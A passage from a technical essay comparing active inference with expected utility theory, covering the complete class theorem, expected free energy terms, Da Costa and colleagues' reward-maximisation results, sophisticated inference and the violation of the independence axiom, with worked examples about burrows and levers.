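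Friston and colleagues object that reward explains nothing, because optimal behaviour maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. This is a fair objection to a reward function invented to fit behaviour already observed. Expected utility theory does exclude some behaviour, however, such as caring about the spread of outcomes for its own sake. A prior invented to fit observed behaviour would also be just as circular as a reward. They reply that priors have an independent origin, because evolution selects among models much as a statistician does. But evolution could equally have selected a reward function.

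The paper goes on to replace cost functions with priors in two ways. In the first, the agent's prior over how states change is set by the optimal policy π*:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, π*(sₜ))

Here T gives the true probability of each next state after an action. Suppose the best action in a draughty burrow is to plug the hole. The animal then expects a draughty burrow to become sealed, with the probability that plugging the hole would seal it, and acts to make its observations match this expectation. Since one can write such a prior for any optimal policy, Friston and colleagues conclude that active inference generalises optimal control. The construction reproduces the policy, but one must find the policy before writing the prior.

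The second way starts with a prior over the final state only, and the agent has to infer the actions that would lead there. Friston and colleagues tested this on another mountain car, with 1,024 possible states, five levels of acceleration and 16 time steps. The agent already knew how the car moved, and expected to finish parked and motionless. It worked out for itself that it had to drive away from the goal first. The researchers supplied only the destination, as they would have done by rewarding the final state.

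They also argue that priors can specify behaviour that no value function can. If an agent always moves towards states of higher value, it can never travel in a circle, because each point would have to be better than the one before. Walking and handwriting contain circular movements, which a prior can describe directly. This limit applies to value functions defined over states but not to expected utility, because a utility function over whole histories can rank a completed lap above standing still.

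### The complete class theorem

To support the exchange of costs for priors, Friston and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald first proved. The theorem concerns an agent that doesn't know the state of the world, sees some data and then acts. A decision rule assigns an action to each possible set of data. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states that when the number of states is finite, a rule is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss under some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

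An example with payoffs from *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, shows why. Suppose the draught comes from the north or the south, and the animal can't tell which. Plugging the correct hole is worth 10, plugging the wrong one is worth 1, and huddling in a corner is worth 2 either way.

Tossing a coin to choose a hole is worth 5.5 on average wherever the draught comes from, so it dominates huddling. Huddling isn't the best choice under any prior either. If the probability of a north draught is p, plugging north is worth 1 + 9p and plugging south is worth 10 − 9p, and the larger of these is never below 5.5. The general proof represents each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. Mixtures of rules fill in the space between the points, and the admissible rules lie on the edge nearest to zero loss. The slope of a straight line that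 touches this edge at an admissible rule gives the prior under which that rule is best.

Friston and colleagues emphasise that the same behaviour can come from different pairs of prior and cost function. An animal may always check the north hole first because it thinks a north draught is twice as likely, or because it thinks a north draught is twice as bad. For any positive numbers c(s),

Σ p(s) L(a, s) = Σ [p(s) c(s)] [L(a, s) / c(s)]

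where L(a, s) is the loss from action a in state s. After rescaling, the first bracket is a new prior and the second a new loss, and the agent's choices are unchanged.

The loss function is still needed despite this redundancy. Dividing by c(s) scales the losses of all actions in a state by the same factor, so if plugging the hole was better than huddling in that state, it still is. If every action had the same loss, every rule would be equally good, whatever the prior. In stating the theorem, Rougier takes the loss function as given and finds only the prior. That prior also concerns a fact the agent can't change, such as where the draught comes from, while the priors in the 2012 paper concern what the agent will do. Friston and colleagues say only that their substitution "is related to" the theorem. The theorem shows that it is hard to distinguish beliefs from costs by observing behaviour.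 The further claim that beliefs can replace costs depends on the rule that agents act to fulfil their beliefs.

### The list of special cases

After 2012, the argument that expected utility is a special case shifted from priors to the terms of the score. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) already presented expected utility and exploration bonuses as natural consequences of one formulation. The clearest derivation is in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021), which removes terms from expected free energy and identifies what is left with an established theory.

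Without the preferences, the agent only maximises information gain, which is the aim of optimal experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment. Without information gain, the agent minimises expected surprisal, which Sajid and colleagues equate with maximising expected utility. Without ambiguity, it minimises risk. Engineers call this KL control, or divergence control, and use it to steer a system towards a desired distribution of states.

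The three burrows compared earlier show how much the choice of terms matters. With risk measured over observations, each reduced score picks a different burrow:

| Term removed | What the agent does | Established theory | Burrow chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Maximises information gain | Optimal experimental design | Old |
| Information gain | Minimises expected surprisal | Expected utility | Always-warm |
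| Ambiguity | Minimises risk | Divergence control | Sealed |
| None | Minimises expected free energy | Active inference | Always-warm |

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, give a longer list that includes reinforcement learning, risk-sensitive control, artificial curiosity and empowerment (seeking states that keep many options open). They say that active inference "does not pretend to replace" these theories, which generally arise from it when one ignores some kind of uncertainty. For example, ignoring uncertainty about hidden states is supposed to give optimal control and reinforcement learning. That alone does not give expected utility, because an agent that sees the state still minimises risk, which differs from expected surprisal by the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Sajid and colleagues therefore also remove the entropy when they derive expected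 utility over states.

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) make the most general claim, that any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions could in theory be rewritten as active inference. The main assumption is that the agent is "precise", meaning that the full course of events outside it determines everything it senses and does. They leave out the agent's own representation of the world. The agent's "predictions" are the probabilities of events given a course of action, and its "preferences" are the probabilities of the same events before one knows which course of action it will take.

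With a finite number of possible courses of events, the result takes one line. Let s be a course of events in which the agent does a. Because s determines a, P(s | a) = P(s) / P(a), and so

ln P(s | a) − ln P(s) = −ln P(a)

The average of the left-hand side is the expected free energy as they define it, so the actions with the lowest expected free energy are the most probable. This holds for every precise agent, including one that minimises its reward, because the definition of preference already assumes that an agent chooses according to where it is usually found. Someone who always bets on red at a European roulette table loses 19 spins in 37 on average, so on this definition they have a slight preference for losing.

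### What it takes to contain another theory

Whether these results mean that active inference contains expected utility theory depends on what "contains" means. In the weakest sense, one formula contains another if deleting some of its terms gives the other. Adding any term to expected utility, however arbitrary, produces a formula that contains expected utility in this sense.

Calling expected utility a special case is more informative if it follows from active inference under stated conditions, as Newton's mechanics follows from relativity at low speeds. Active inference can meet this standard in some cases. If all plans offer the same information gain, expected free energy ranks them by expected utility. Otherwise, the preference precision λ determines how much the difference in information gain matters. Information gain about a hidden state with two possible values lies between 0 and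 0.693 nats, so in a one-step choice the plan with the higher expected utility ranks higher whenever λ times its advantage in expected utility is more than 0.693. Preferences can also be set aside under a stated condition. Sajid and colleagues set the preference term to zero. No distribution over several outcomes strictly allows this, but giving all outcomes equal probability makes the term a constant, which has the same effect on choices.

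One theory might also contain another by explaining when it is good to follow the other. Sajid and colleagues claim this too, saying that maximising expected utility is optimal only when the other terms vanish. In statistical decision theory, however, a Bayes-optimal rule is by definition one that minimises expected loss, so an agent that gives up utility for information it will never use is not Bayes-optimal. Calling it optimal requires a separate argument that the information is worth having for its own sake.

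In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) gave the name "subsumption thesis" to the claim that expected utility, as economists use it to describe agents, is an edge case of active inference. Kuhn offers several counterexamples, and points out that the thesis, if true, would have large consequences outside neuroscience. Mainstream welfare economics adds up the welfare of individuals who are assumed to maximise expected utility, and economists use the results to advise governments. If expected utility describes only a small part of optimal behaviour, that advice has a weaker foundation than they suppose.

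## The view that it is expected utility in another notation, and when it maximises reward

The founders of active inference start with expectations and derive utilities from them. One can also read the formula in reverse, starting with utilities and treating the preference distribution as only a way of writing them down. On this reading, instrumental value is expected utility in another notation.

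### Gershman's argument

Gershman starts from a postulate in many active inference papers, that the utility of an observation equals its log probability, u(o) = ln p(o). This makes instrumental value the same as expected utility by definition, so how much the postulate claims about animals depends on where the probabilities come from. If they were an animal's real predictions, which researchers could measure without looking at its choices, the postulate would be a bold claim. Proponents usually take the safer option of choosing the probabilities to fit the utilities. In that case, Gershman writes, the theory is "potentially just Bayesian decision theory in disguise". In Bayesian decision theory, an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility under them.

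Suppose there are two models of the laboratory animal that can receive food, nothing or a shock. One uses the utilities from the earlier example, and the other uses the matching preferred probabilities and scores levers by expected surprisal. Both predict the same choice between any two levers, so no experiment with levers could favour either model.

The theory involves a stronger claim if the preferred probabilities are also beliefs. Gershman identifies the assumption that would make them beliefs, which is that evolution has equipped animals to believe that low-utility states are improbable, because ancestors who spent a lot of time in such states left fewer descendants. Gershman doesn't settle whether this is reasonable, and mentions people born into poverty as a case in which bad outcomes are probable. The equivalence with decision theory holds either way, because it only requires the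 preferred probabilities to correspond numerically to utilities.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, explains the connection similarly. It turns rewards into preferences with the same exponential construction, and notes that control as inference, a technique that treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference, does this too. It adds that active inference can choose actions without a specified reward. A designer can write preferences directly as probabilities, but the logarithms of those probabilities are then a reward function.

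### The translation in both directions

When there are finitely many possible observations, the earlier construction turns any finite utilities into a preference distribution whose expected surprisal is ln Z − λE[u], so expected surprisal and expected utility rank all courses of action the same way. Each choice of λ gives exactly one distribution, because only one value of ln Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Conversely, for any preference distribution without zeros, taking ln P̃(o) as the utility makes expected utility equal to minus the expected surprisal.

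Several distributions can represent the same preferences. Two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So two preference distributions without zeros are equivalent, as far as expected surprisal goes, exactly when

ln P̃′(o) = k ln P̃(o) + constant, with k > 0

One distribution must be a power of the other, rescaled to sum to 1. For example, doubling λ squares the animal's preferred probabilities and rescales them.

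Converting utilities into probabilities and back gives λu(o) − ln Z instead of u(o). With λ at 1, the animal's utilities of 2, 0 and −2 become −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143. The differences between them stay the same, but the zero point shifts. The zero has no meaning in expected utility theory, so the shift doesn't matter when the possible observations and the number of steps are fixed, but it does matter when comparing surprisals across tasks. If the animal could also hear a loud noise, with a utility of 0, ln Z would rise from 2.143 to 2.254, and the surprisal of food would rise from 0.143 to 0.254 even though the animal liked food as much as before.

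The translation also requires the designer to set a scale by choosing λ, which matters once information gain enters the score. Two distributions that represent the same preferences in utility theory can lead a full active inference agent to different choices. Gershman shows that the instrumental term is expected utility rewritten, but the argument doesn't extend to the whole of expected free energy.

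The same identity holds for whole histories. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, treat each history as an outcome and its total reward as a utility, and call the resulting identity the foundation for active inference. They also describe a more radical exchange, which alters beliefs as well as preferences. Like the earlier exchange between priors and losses, it moves a factor from one to the other, here from the utility of each outcome to its probability:

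p′(o) ∝ (1 + βu(o)) p(o), u′(o) = u(o) / (1 + βu(o))

Here β is any number that keeps 1 + βu(o) positive. The new expected utility is E[u] / (1 + βE[u]), which rises whenever E[u] rises, so the agent's choices stay the same.

Suppose warmth has a utility of 1, cold has a utility of 0, and β is 1. An animal that assigns a probability of 0.9 to being warm in one burrow and 0.5 in another makes the same choice as an animal that assigns 0.947 and 0.667 but values warmth half as much. Translating utility into surprisal changes less, because it rewrites the animal's preferences but keeps its predictions the same.

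### The same result in agent foundations

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies what agents and goals are in mathematical terms. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) arrived at the same translation from the theory of data compression. An efficient code uses short descriptions for probable outcomes and long ones for improbable ones. Morse code roughly does this, using one dot for the common letter e and four symbols for the rare letter q. In an ideal code, the length of an outcome's description equals the outcome's surprisal in bits.

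Wentworth uses two models of the world. The first gives the probability of each outcome under a course of action, and the second defines a code for describing outcomes. Optimising the world means acting so that outcomes have shorter descriptions, on average, in that code. For example, if the second model makes a house probable and a pile of lumber improbable, someone who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description. The average length is the cross-entropy of the two models, and the second model serves as a preference distribution.

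Wentworth hoped that this would give utility functions more meaning, because one could see any expected utility maximiser as making the world look like a particular model. Cross-entropy is entropy plus divergence, so such an agent makes the world both more predictable and more like that model. If the agent can't affect the entropy, only the resemblance matters. Wentworth shows that one can always redescribe a problem so that the entropy is fixed, by including more facts in the outcome.

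In the earlier choice between a sealed burrow, which is warm 95 per cent of the time, and one that is always warm, the always-warm burrow had the lower expected surprisal and the sealed one had the lower divergence. We now count the temperatures of both burrows as part of the outcome, wherever the animal sleeps, along with what it feels, and assume that its preferences give equal probability to every combination of the two temperatures. The entropy is then 0.199 nats whatever the animal does. The divergence is 1.386 nats for the sealed burrow and 1.239 for the always-warm one, so both measures now favour the always-warm burrow. Whether matching a distribution agrees with maximising expected utility therefore depends on how much of the world one counts as part of the outcome.

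The proof requires a finite set of outcomes. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked about an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an agent has no best outcome, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth replied that Z is infinite in this case, so every outcome would need infinitely many bits. The differences between outcomes remain finite, and choices depend only on them. One can find these differences by capping the number of paperclips at n and letting n grow. Only the ln Z term of the description length grows without limit, and it is the same for every outcome.

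Another commenter, localdeity, objected that the number of bits saved is a poor measure of how much better the world has become. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent likes three quarters of them. Describing one of the states it likes takes 99.58 bits instead of 100, however much it hates the others. Wentworth answered that utilities have no absolute scale, while compression gives a meaningful sense of whether a change is large or small. But the scale of compression is arbitrary too, because doubling the code's free number λ doubles the difference in length between any two descriptions without changing any choices.

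Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* ends with the guess that Friston had already said all this. A reader, mattmacdermott, later confirmed the guess in a comment. Wentworth's cross-entropy is the extrinsic value in expected free energy with the sign reversed. Friston also often obtains preferences by applying a softmax function to utilities, as Wentworth does. Expected free energy also has an information term, which has no counterpart in the post.

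### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Because of the other terms, an agent that minimises expected free energy need not maximise expected utility. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when it does so anyway. They begin with an agent that can observe the state directly, so that there is no ambiguity and expected free energy is the risk over states. Each state has a reward, and the preferred probability of a sequence of states is proportional to exp(λR), where R is the total reward of the sequence. For a plan a, this gives

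G(a) = ln Z − λE[R | a] − H(a)

where H(a) is the entropy of the sequence of states that the plan would bring. The agent therefore maximises λ times the expected reward, plus an entropy.

As λ grows, reward gains weight relative to entropy. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit, any plan that minimises expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of any plan. If several plans tie, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy, which they describe as keeping its options open.

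A short calculation shows how large λ has to be. Let a* be a plan with the highest expected reward, and let a be the plan that the agent chooses. Since G(a) is no larger than G(a*),

E[R | a*] − E[R | a] ≤ [H(a) − H(a*)] / λ ≤ ln N / λ

where N is the number of possible sequences of states. With a thousand sequences and λ at 100, the agent gives up at most 0.07 units of reward. There are only finitely many plans, so above some finite value of λ it gives up nothing.

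This calculation uses only the fact that the entropy is bounded, so any other bounded term would give the same result. The theorem therefore shows that an active inference agent can imitate a reward maximiser if its preferences are sharp enough, but not that expected free energy is a good guide to reward in general. If the preferences are not sharp enough, there can be a gap between the two agents, which Wei analyses using reinforcement learning theory.

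The agent also has to compare its plans before λ goes to infinity. If it first made its preferences infinitely sharp, every state except the most rewarding ones would have a preferred probability of zero. Any plan that might miss the best states would then have an infinite score, so a plan that succeeded nine times in ten would tie with one that succeeded once in ten.

### Looking one step ahead and further

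The best plan may collect less reward than the best policy, because a plan can't respond to what happens. Da Costa and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard, Bellman optimality. A policy is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every time, its expected future reward is at least as high as that of any other policy.

The classic way to find such a policy is backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to study chess. The agent first works out the best final action in each state it might be in. It then works out the best action one step earlier, assuming it will take the best final action, and continues back to the present. In Da Costa and colleagues' example, someone who wants to be at the grocery store needs to drive there, and so should first put their shoes on.

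In the version of the standard active inference scheme that Da Costa and colleagues analyse, the agent instead adds up the softmax probabilities of plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the highest total. If only one step remains, every plan is a single action and there is no later outcome to respond to. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the scheme is then Bellman optimal in the limit of large λ, but point out that this doesn't hold in general for longer horizons.

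A simple game shows what can go wrong. The agent first goes left or right, and then presses button A or button B. Left leads to a red room or a blue room with equal chance. Button A wins in the red room and button B wins in the blue room. Right leads to a green room, where the agent wins with probability 0.6 whichever button it presses. A win has a reward of 1, and everything else 0. The agent knows all of this and can see which room it is in.

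With λ at 10, and leaving out the constant ln Z, the scores are:

| Course of action | Chance of winning | Entropy of states (nats) | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 0.5 | 0.693 | −5.693 |
| Left, then B | 0.5 | 0.693 | −5.693 |
| Right, then A or B | 0.6 | 0.673 | −6.673 |
| Left, then the button that wins in that room | 1.0 | 0.693 | −10.693 |

The last row is a policy, because the second action depends on the room. The standard scheme only considers plans, so it never scores this row. As a result, the agent mistakenly goes right for any λ above 0.2, and raising λ makes it more certain to do so. Many implementations score each step separately and add the results. This gives more weight to entropy and raises the threshold to 7.1, but the agent still goes right in the limit of large λ.

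Using surprisal doesn't cause the error, because an expected utility maximiser that could only choose between plans would also go right. The translation between utility and surprisal also applies to policies, since each policy, like a plan, leads to a distribution over outcomes.

Rescoring the plans after each observation doesn't help here. If the agent went left, it would see the colour of the room, rescore its plans and press the winning button. But *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* points out that when such an agent chooses its first action, it still compares only fixed continuations. It calculates a 0.5 chance of winning on the left and goes right, so it never gets to adapt its plan to the colour.

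Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure to the scheme adding up all plans, including those the agent would abandon once it knew its state. Adding up plans causes a separate problem when λ is moderate. Suppose one first action leads to a guaranteed reward of 1 or 0, depending on the next action, while another leads to a guaranteed 0.8 either way. With λ at 1, the totals are proportional to e¹ + e⁰ = 3.72 and 2e^0.8 = 4.45, so the agent chooses the second action and gives up the reward of 1. With λ at 10, the best plan dominates the total, and the agent chooses correctly. In the left-right game, no value of λ helps, because none of the available plans is good. If the agent can see the state and every action has a guaranteed result, the best plan earns as much as the best policy, and the standard scheme does well in the limit at any horizon.

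### Sophisticated inference

Friston and colleagues developed a recursive scheme, sophisticated inference, to overcome the restriction to plans. A sophisticated agent has beliefs about its own future beliefs, much as a sophisticated player in game theory has beliefs about other players' beliefs. For each action, the agent works out what it might observe, what it would then believe and what it would do next.

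When the agent can see the state, the version that Da Costa and colleagues analyse is

G(a | s) = D(Q(s′ | a, s) ‖ P̃(s′)) + E[G(a′ | s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that minimises G from there. The second term is absent at the last step. The original scheme instead averages over the next actions, weighting them by a softmax of their scores.

In the left-right game, the agent evaluates the buttons first. With ln Z left out again, button A scores −10 in the red room and button B scores 0. Lower scores are preferred, so the agent assumes that it would press A there, and likewise B in the blue room. Going left therefore scores −0.693 − 10 = −10.693, while going right still scores −6.673. The agent goes left, and would do so for every positive λ.

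The recursion has the same structure as backward induction. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the two coincide as λ goes to infinity, so sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, reached a similar recursion by scoring policies instead of plans. They treat expected free energy as a negative value function, where the reward at each step is the log preferred probability of the observation plus an information term. An agent can minimise expected free energy with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning. This supports the view that much of the difference is notation.

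These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The sets of states, actions and observations are finite, and the agent knows the rewards and the probability of each next state after each action. If it can't see the state, its beliefs must be the exact Bayesian posterior, and the recursion runs over possible beliefs instead of possible states. The score then also includes ambiguity, but this term is bounded, so a large enough λ outweighs it.

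Practical programs often break these conditions. To save computation, the scheme of Friston and colleagues stops exploring an action or observation whose probability falls below a threshold, such as 1/16. An agent with that threshold would ignore a 5 per cent chance of a fatal fall, however much it preferred to live. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the published scheme doesn't generally perform exact inference, and that its rewards will depend on how accurate its inferences are. They still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward-maximising tasks. The left-right game supports that expectation for tasks where the best response depends on chance events, but not for tasks where a fixed plan is enough.

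Comparisons with expected utility also need to distinguish fixed plans from policies that respond to observations. Friston and colleagues introduce their scheme with a game in which either the left or the right arm of a machine pays out and the other loses money. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals which is which, and a player who has tried the left or right arm can't switch. They say that the game confounds agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true of fixed sequences, but Bayesian decision theory also allows the policy of pulling the middle arm and then the arm it indicates, which always wins. Pulling the middle arm, like sniffing before plugging a hole, needs no separate reward for information.

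Friston and colleagues note that in the limit of large λ, sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while accounting for how its beliefs will change. They say the difference is that Bayes-adaptive methods accept any reward function, whereas expected free energy is derived from first principles.

### What a new notation can still offer

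Proponents can accept the translation and still defend the notation as a source of new ideas, because two formulas that rank every action alike can suggest different ways of computing the ranking. Gershman also allows for this, saying that the theory can make distinctive predictions if writing utilities as probabilities leads to different approximations or neural mechanisms.

One example is planning without a search tree. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* argues that the advantage of sophisticated inference comes from letting later actions depend on later states, and that a tree is only one way to represent this dependence. An agent can instead keep a joint probability distribution over future states and actions, and adjust it to minimise variational free energy. In the left-right game, this distribution would pair the red room with button A and the blue room with button B. The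 policy is then the probability of each action given the state. If the agent treated actions and states as independent to save computation, it would lose this pairing and could only follow fixed plans.

The paper tests the idea in a maze with five locations in a ring, two of which might hold the prize. Visiting a cue reveals the right one but then moves the agent to a random place on the ring. Winning is worth 1, ending at the wrong location is worth −1, and a safe exit is worth 0.33. The agent can only win reliably if it visits the cue and then chooses its next move according to where it lands. Sophisticated inference and the new method both solved the maze. A version that sought information but treated actions and states as independent could not reach the prize reliably, and versions without an information term did not seek the cue.

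This last result doesn't count against expected utility. Guessing between the two locations is worth nothing on average, so a reward maximiser that foresaw its future beliefs would visit the cue to earn 1 instead of 0.33. The planners without an information term calculated no such benefit, because the distribution they used let later actions depend on the location of the prize whether or not they had seen the cue. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a planner can get the benefits of sophisticated inference without a tree search.

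Proponents also use the probabilistic notation to suggest how neurons might do the calculations. In the account by Friston and colleagues, one quantity, v, stands for the voltage across the membranes of a group of neurons, and another, s, for their average firing rate. The voltage changes in proportion to a prediction error, which is the difference between the log probability that the model supports and the log of the current belief:

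dv/dt = E[ln P(o, s)] − ln Q(s)

A softmax function then turns voltages into firing rates, which represent the belief. When the error reaches zero, the belief stops changing. But these equations describe how an animal infers the state of the world, and an animal with ordinary utilities could infer it in the same way. Finding such neurons would support this account of perception without showing that the brain stores its goals as probabilities. For that, researchers would need evidence that preferences and predictions share a format.

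Behaviour is another possible source of evidence. Da Costa and colleagues propose fitting competing models to people's choices, and cite studies in which people explore both randomly and in a directed way, and keep their options open. Such comparisons cannot distinguish instrumental value from expected utility, because the two always imply the same choices. They could only detect the effect of the other terms in expected free energy. Even that is difficult because, as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge, exploration usually helps people earn more reward in the long run. The most informative experiments would therefore offer people information they could never use.

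## The view that it is a different objective: matching a distribution of outcomes

The translation between utility and surprisal covers only the instrumental term of expected free energy. The full quantity can rank courses of action in an order that no assignment of utilities to outcomes would reproduce, so some researchers regard it as a different objective. An expected utility maximiser tries to get the best outcomes as often as possible, whereas an agent that minimises expected free energy tries to make its outcomes follow the preference distribution, in which good outcomes are common and bad ones are rare but still happen.

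### How spread improves the score

The contrast is clearest in a fully observed world, where expected free energy is the risk alone:

G = D(Q(o) ‖ P̃(o)) = −Σ Q(o) ln P̃(o) − H[Q(o)]

An action can score well by leading to preferred outcomes or to a wide spread of outcomes, which the entropy term rewards. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that this term therefore favours actions whose consequences roughly match the desired distribution, rather than actions aimed at the one best outcome.

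The laboratory animal shows how much difference this makes. Its first lever never does anything, while its second gives food with a probability of 0.45 and a shock with a probability of 0.55. With λ at 1, the levers compare as follows:

| | First lever | Second lever |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | −0.2 |
| Expected surprisal (nats) | 2.143 | 2.343 |
| Entropy of outcomes (nats) | 0 | 0.688 |
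| Expected free energy (nats) | 2.143 | 1.655 |

Expected free energy reverses the ranking, because the entropy of the gamble outweighs its 0.2 nats of extra surprisal. This animal would accept up to a 66 per cent chance of a shock, with food otherwise, rather than be certain of getting nothing. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would accept at most a 50 per cent chance.

The preference precision λ determines which term is larger. The gap in expected surprisal is 0.2λ, while the entropy is 0.688 for every λ, so the first lever scores better again once λ exceeds about 3.44. This is an instance of the large-λ theorem, but the preferences have to be very sharp. At λ ≈ 3.44, the preferred probability of a shock is about one in a million.

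Suppose a third lever always gives food. It scores 0.143, the surprisal of food. A fourth gives food, nothing or a shock with exactly the preferred probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Its divergence is zero, the lowest possible score, so the animal would choose it over certain food. Economists say that certain food stochastically dominates the fourth lever, because the fourth lever can only produce the same result or a worse one. Raising λ makes the fourth lever give food more often, but at every finite λ the animal still prefers it to certain food.

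Matching makes more sense when the agent wants the mixture that the preference distribution describes. An animal might do best if it foraged on 60 per cent of days and rested on the others. A utility function over whole histories could also represent this goal, by giving high utility to histories with the right mixture. That utility function would not make the animal gamble on a single day, whereas the divergence rewards a spread of outcomes even when the agent acts only once.

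Da Costa and colleagues describe this preference as keeping options open, which suggests that the agent can later choose among the outcomes, but the second lever gives the animal no such choice. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) compares active inference with empowerment, a theory that does measure control. Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions could carry about what it will observe. If the animal had three buttons, one that reliably produced food, one that produced nothing and one that produced a shock, its empowerment would be ln 3, or 1.099 nats. If it had only one button, which produced the three outcomes at random with equal probability, its empowerment would be zero, although the entropy of the outcomes would still be 1.099 nats.

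### The conflict with the independence axiom

Because entropy isn't linear in the probabilities, the divergence isn't either. If the animal tosses a fair coin to decide which lever to press, it gets nothing with a probability of 0.5, food with 0.225 and a shock with 0.275. The expected surprisal is 2.243 nats, halfway between the values for the two levers. But the entropy is 1.037 nats, which is higher than for either lever, so the coin toss has a divergence of 1.206 nats, lower than either lever's.

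This breaks the independence axiom. According to the axiom, if the animal prefers the second lever to the first, it must keep that preference when we mix the same third lottery into both. Suppose the third lottery is the second lever itself, with a weight of one half. Mixing the second lever with itself changes nothing, so it still scores 1.655. Mixing it with the first lever gives the coin toss, which scores 1.206. The animal now prefers the mixture that contains the first lever, so its preference has reversed.

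The other three axioms still hold. Every lottery has a numerical score, so the animal can compare any two lotteries and its preferences are transitive. If the preference distribution has no zeros, the score also varies continuously with the probabilities.

Breaking the axiom can make an agent abandon its plans. Before the toss, the animal prefers to press whichever lever the coin selects. If the coin then selects the first lever and the animal rescores its options, it compares 2.143 with 1.655 and presses the second lever instead. An animal that foresaw this would know the toss could not give it the mixture it wanted.

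Wei proves a related result for agents that can't see the state. With ordinary rewards, the expected reward of an action is linear in the agent's beliefs, so a belief halfway between two others gives a reward halfway between theirs. The one-step reward that corresponds to expected free energy is concave in the beliefs, so the halfway belief can give a reward higher than that midpoint.

Gottwald and Braun identify a computational difficulty that has the same source. Ordinary variational inference fits beliefs to a fixed target, but in the most common form of active inference the target changes with the agent's predictions, because the scores of actions depend non-linearly on them. Programs usually avoid this problem by optimising beliefs about states and beliefs about actions separately, with a different free energy for each. In Gottwald and Braun's simple grid-world simulations, agents that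 took the extra dependence into account could behave very differently from agents that ignored it.

People break the independence axiom too, so a theory of human behaviour may not need to satisfy it. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the classic version of the problem, people choose between the lotteries in each of these pairs:

| | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
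| First pair | 1 million for certain | 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with 0.89, nothing with 0.01 |
| Second pair | 1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A in the first pair and B in the second. Neither expected utility nor divergence minimisation can explain this, whatever utilities the three amounts have. Set the utility of nothing at zero, and let x be λ times the difference 0.11u(1 million) − 0.10u(5 million). In both pairs, A's expected surprisal is lower than B's by x. The entropies of A and B are 0 and 0.380 nats in the first pair, and 0.347 and 0.325 in the second. An agent that minimises divergence therefore chooses A in the first pair only if x is above 0.380, and B in the second only if x is below −0.021. Both conditions can't hold at once, so the agent never makes the usual human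 choices, though it can make the opposite ones, B and then A. People seem to give extra weight to certainty, whereas the entropy term counts against it.

### When the same gamble counts as noise

In a partly observed world, the score of the second lever also depends on how the model divides its randomness between states and observations. Suppose that in the model, pressing the lever leads to one of two states, "food delivered" or "shock delivered", and the animal observes the state without error. The ambiguity is then zero, and the expected free energy is 1.655, as before. Now suppose the model has a single state, "lever pressed", which produces a sensation of food with probability 0.45 and a shock with probability 0.55. The predicted observations are the same, but all their entropy now counts as ambiguity.

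A model can also fall between these two. The lever might enter one of two modes with equal probability, and give food with a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The overall probability of food is again 0.45.

| Source of the randomness | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only | 0.688 | 1.655 | 0 | 1.655 |
| Two modes, each with some noise | 0.275 | 1.655 | 0.413 | 2.068 |
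| Observation noise only | 0 | 1.655 | 0.688 | 2.343 |

The first lever scores 2.143 in each case, so the animal gambles under the first two models and refuses under the third. The animal could not tell from any record of how often the lever gave food whether the first or the third model was right. The expected utility of the lever is −0.2 under every model.

Da Costa and colleagues prove a general version for preferences over states. As λ goes to infinity, the agent chooses, among the plans that tie for the highest expected reward, the one with the greatest entropy of states minus the average entropy of observations given the states. It therefore favors plans that make the states more random and the observations less random once the state is known.

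In the first row, the bonus of 0.688 nats is information gain, because the animal doesn't know whether food or a shock will come until after it presses the lever. But pressing the lever created the uncertainty that the observation then removes. The formula treats this the same as finding out something that was already true, such as where a draught comes from.

A modeller could reply that the division isn't arbitrary, because a state should contain whatever affects later events. Food in a tray stays there until the animal eats it, for example, while a flicker in the animal's vision has no lasting effect. This rule gives some guidance for long tasks, but it doesn't help with a one-step choice, which has no later events and where the division can still reverse the ranking.

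### Bounded rationality

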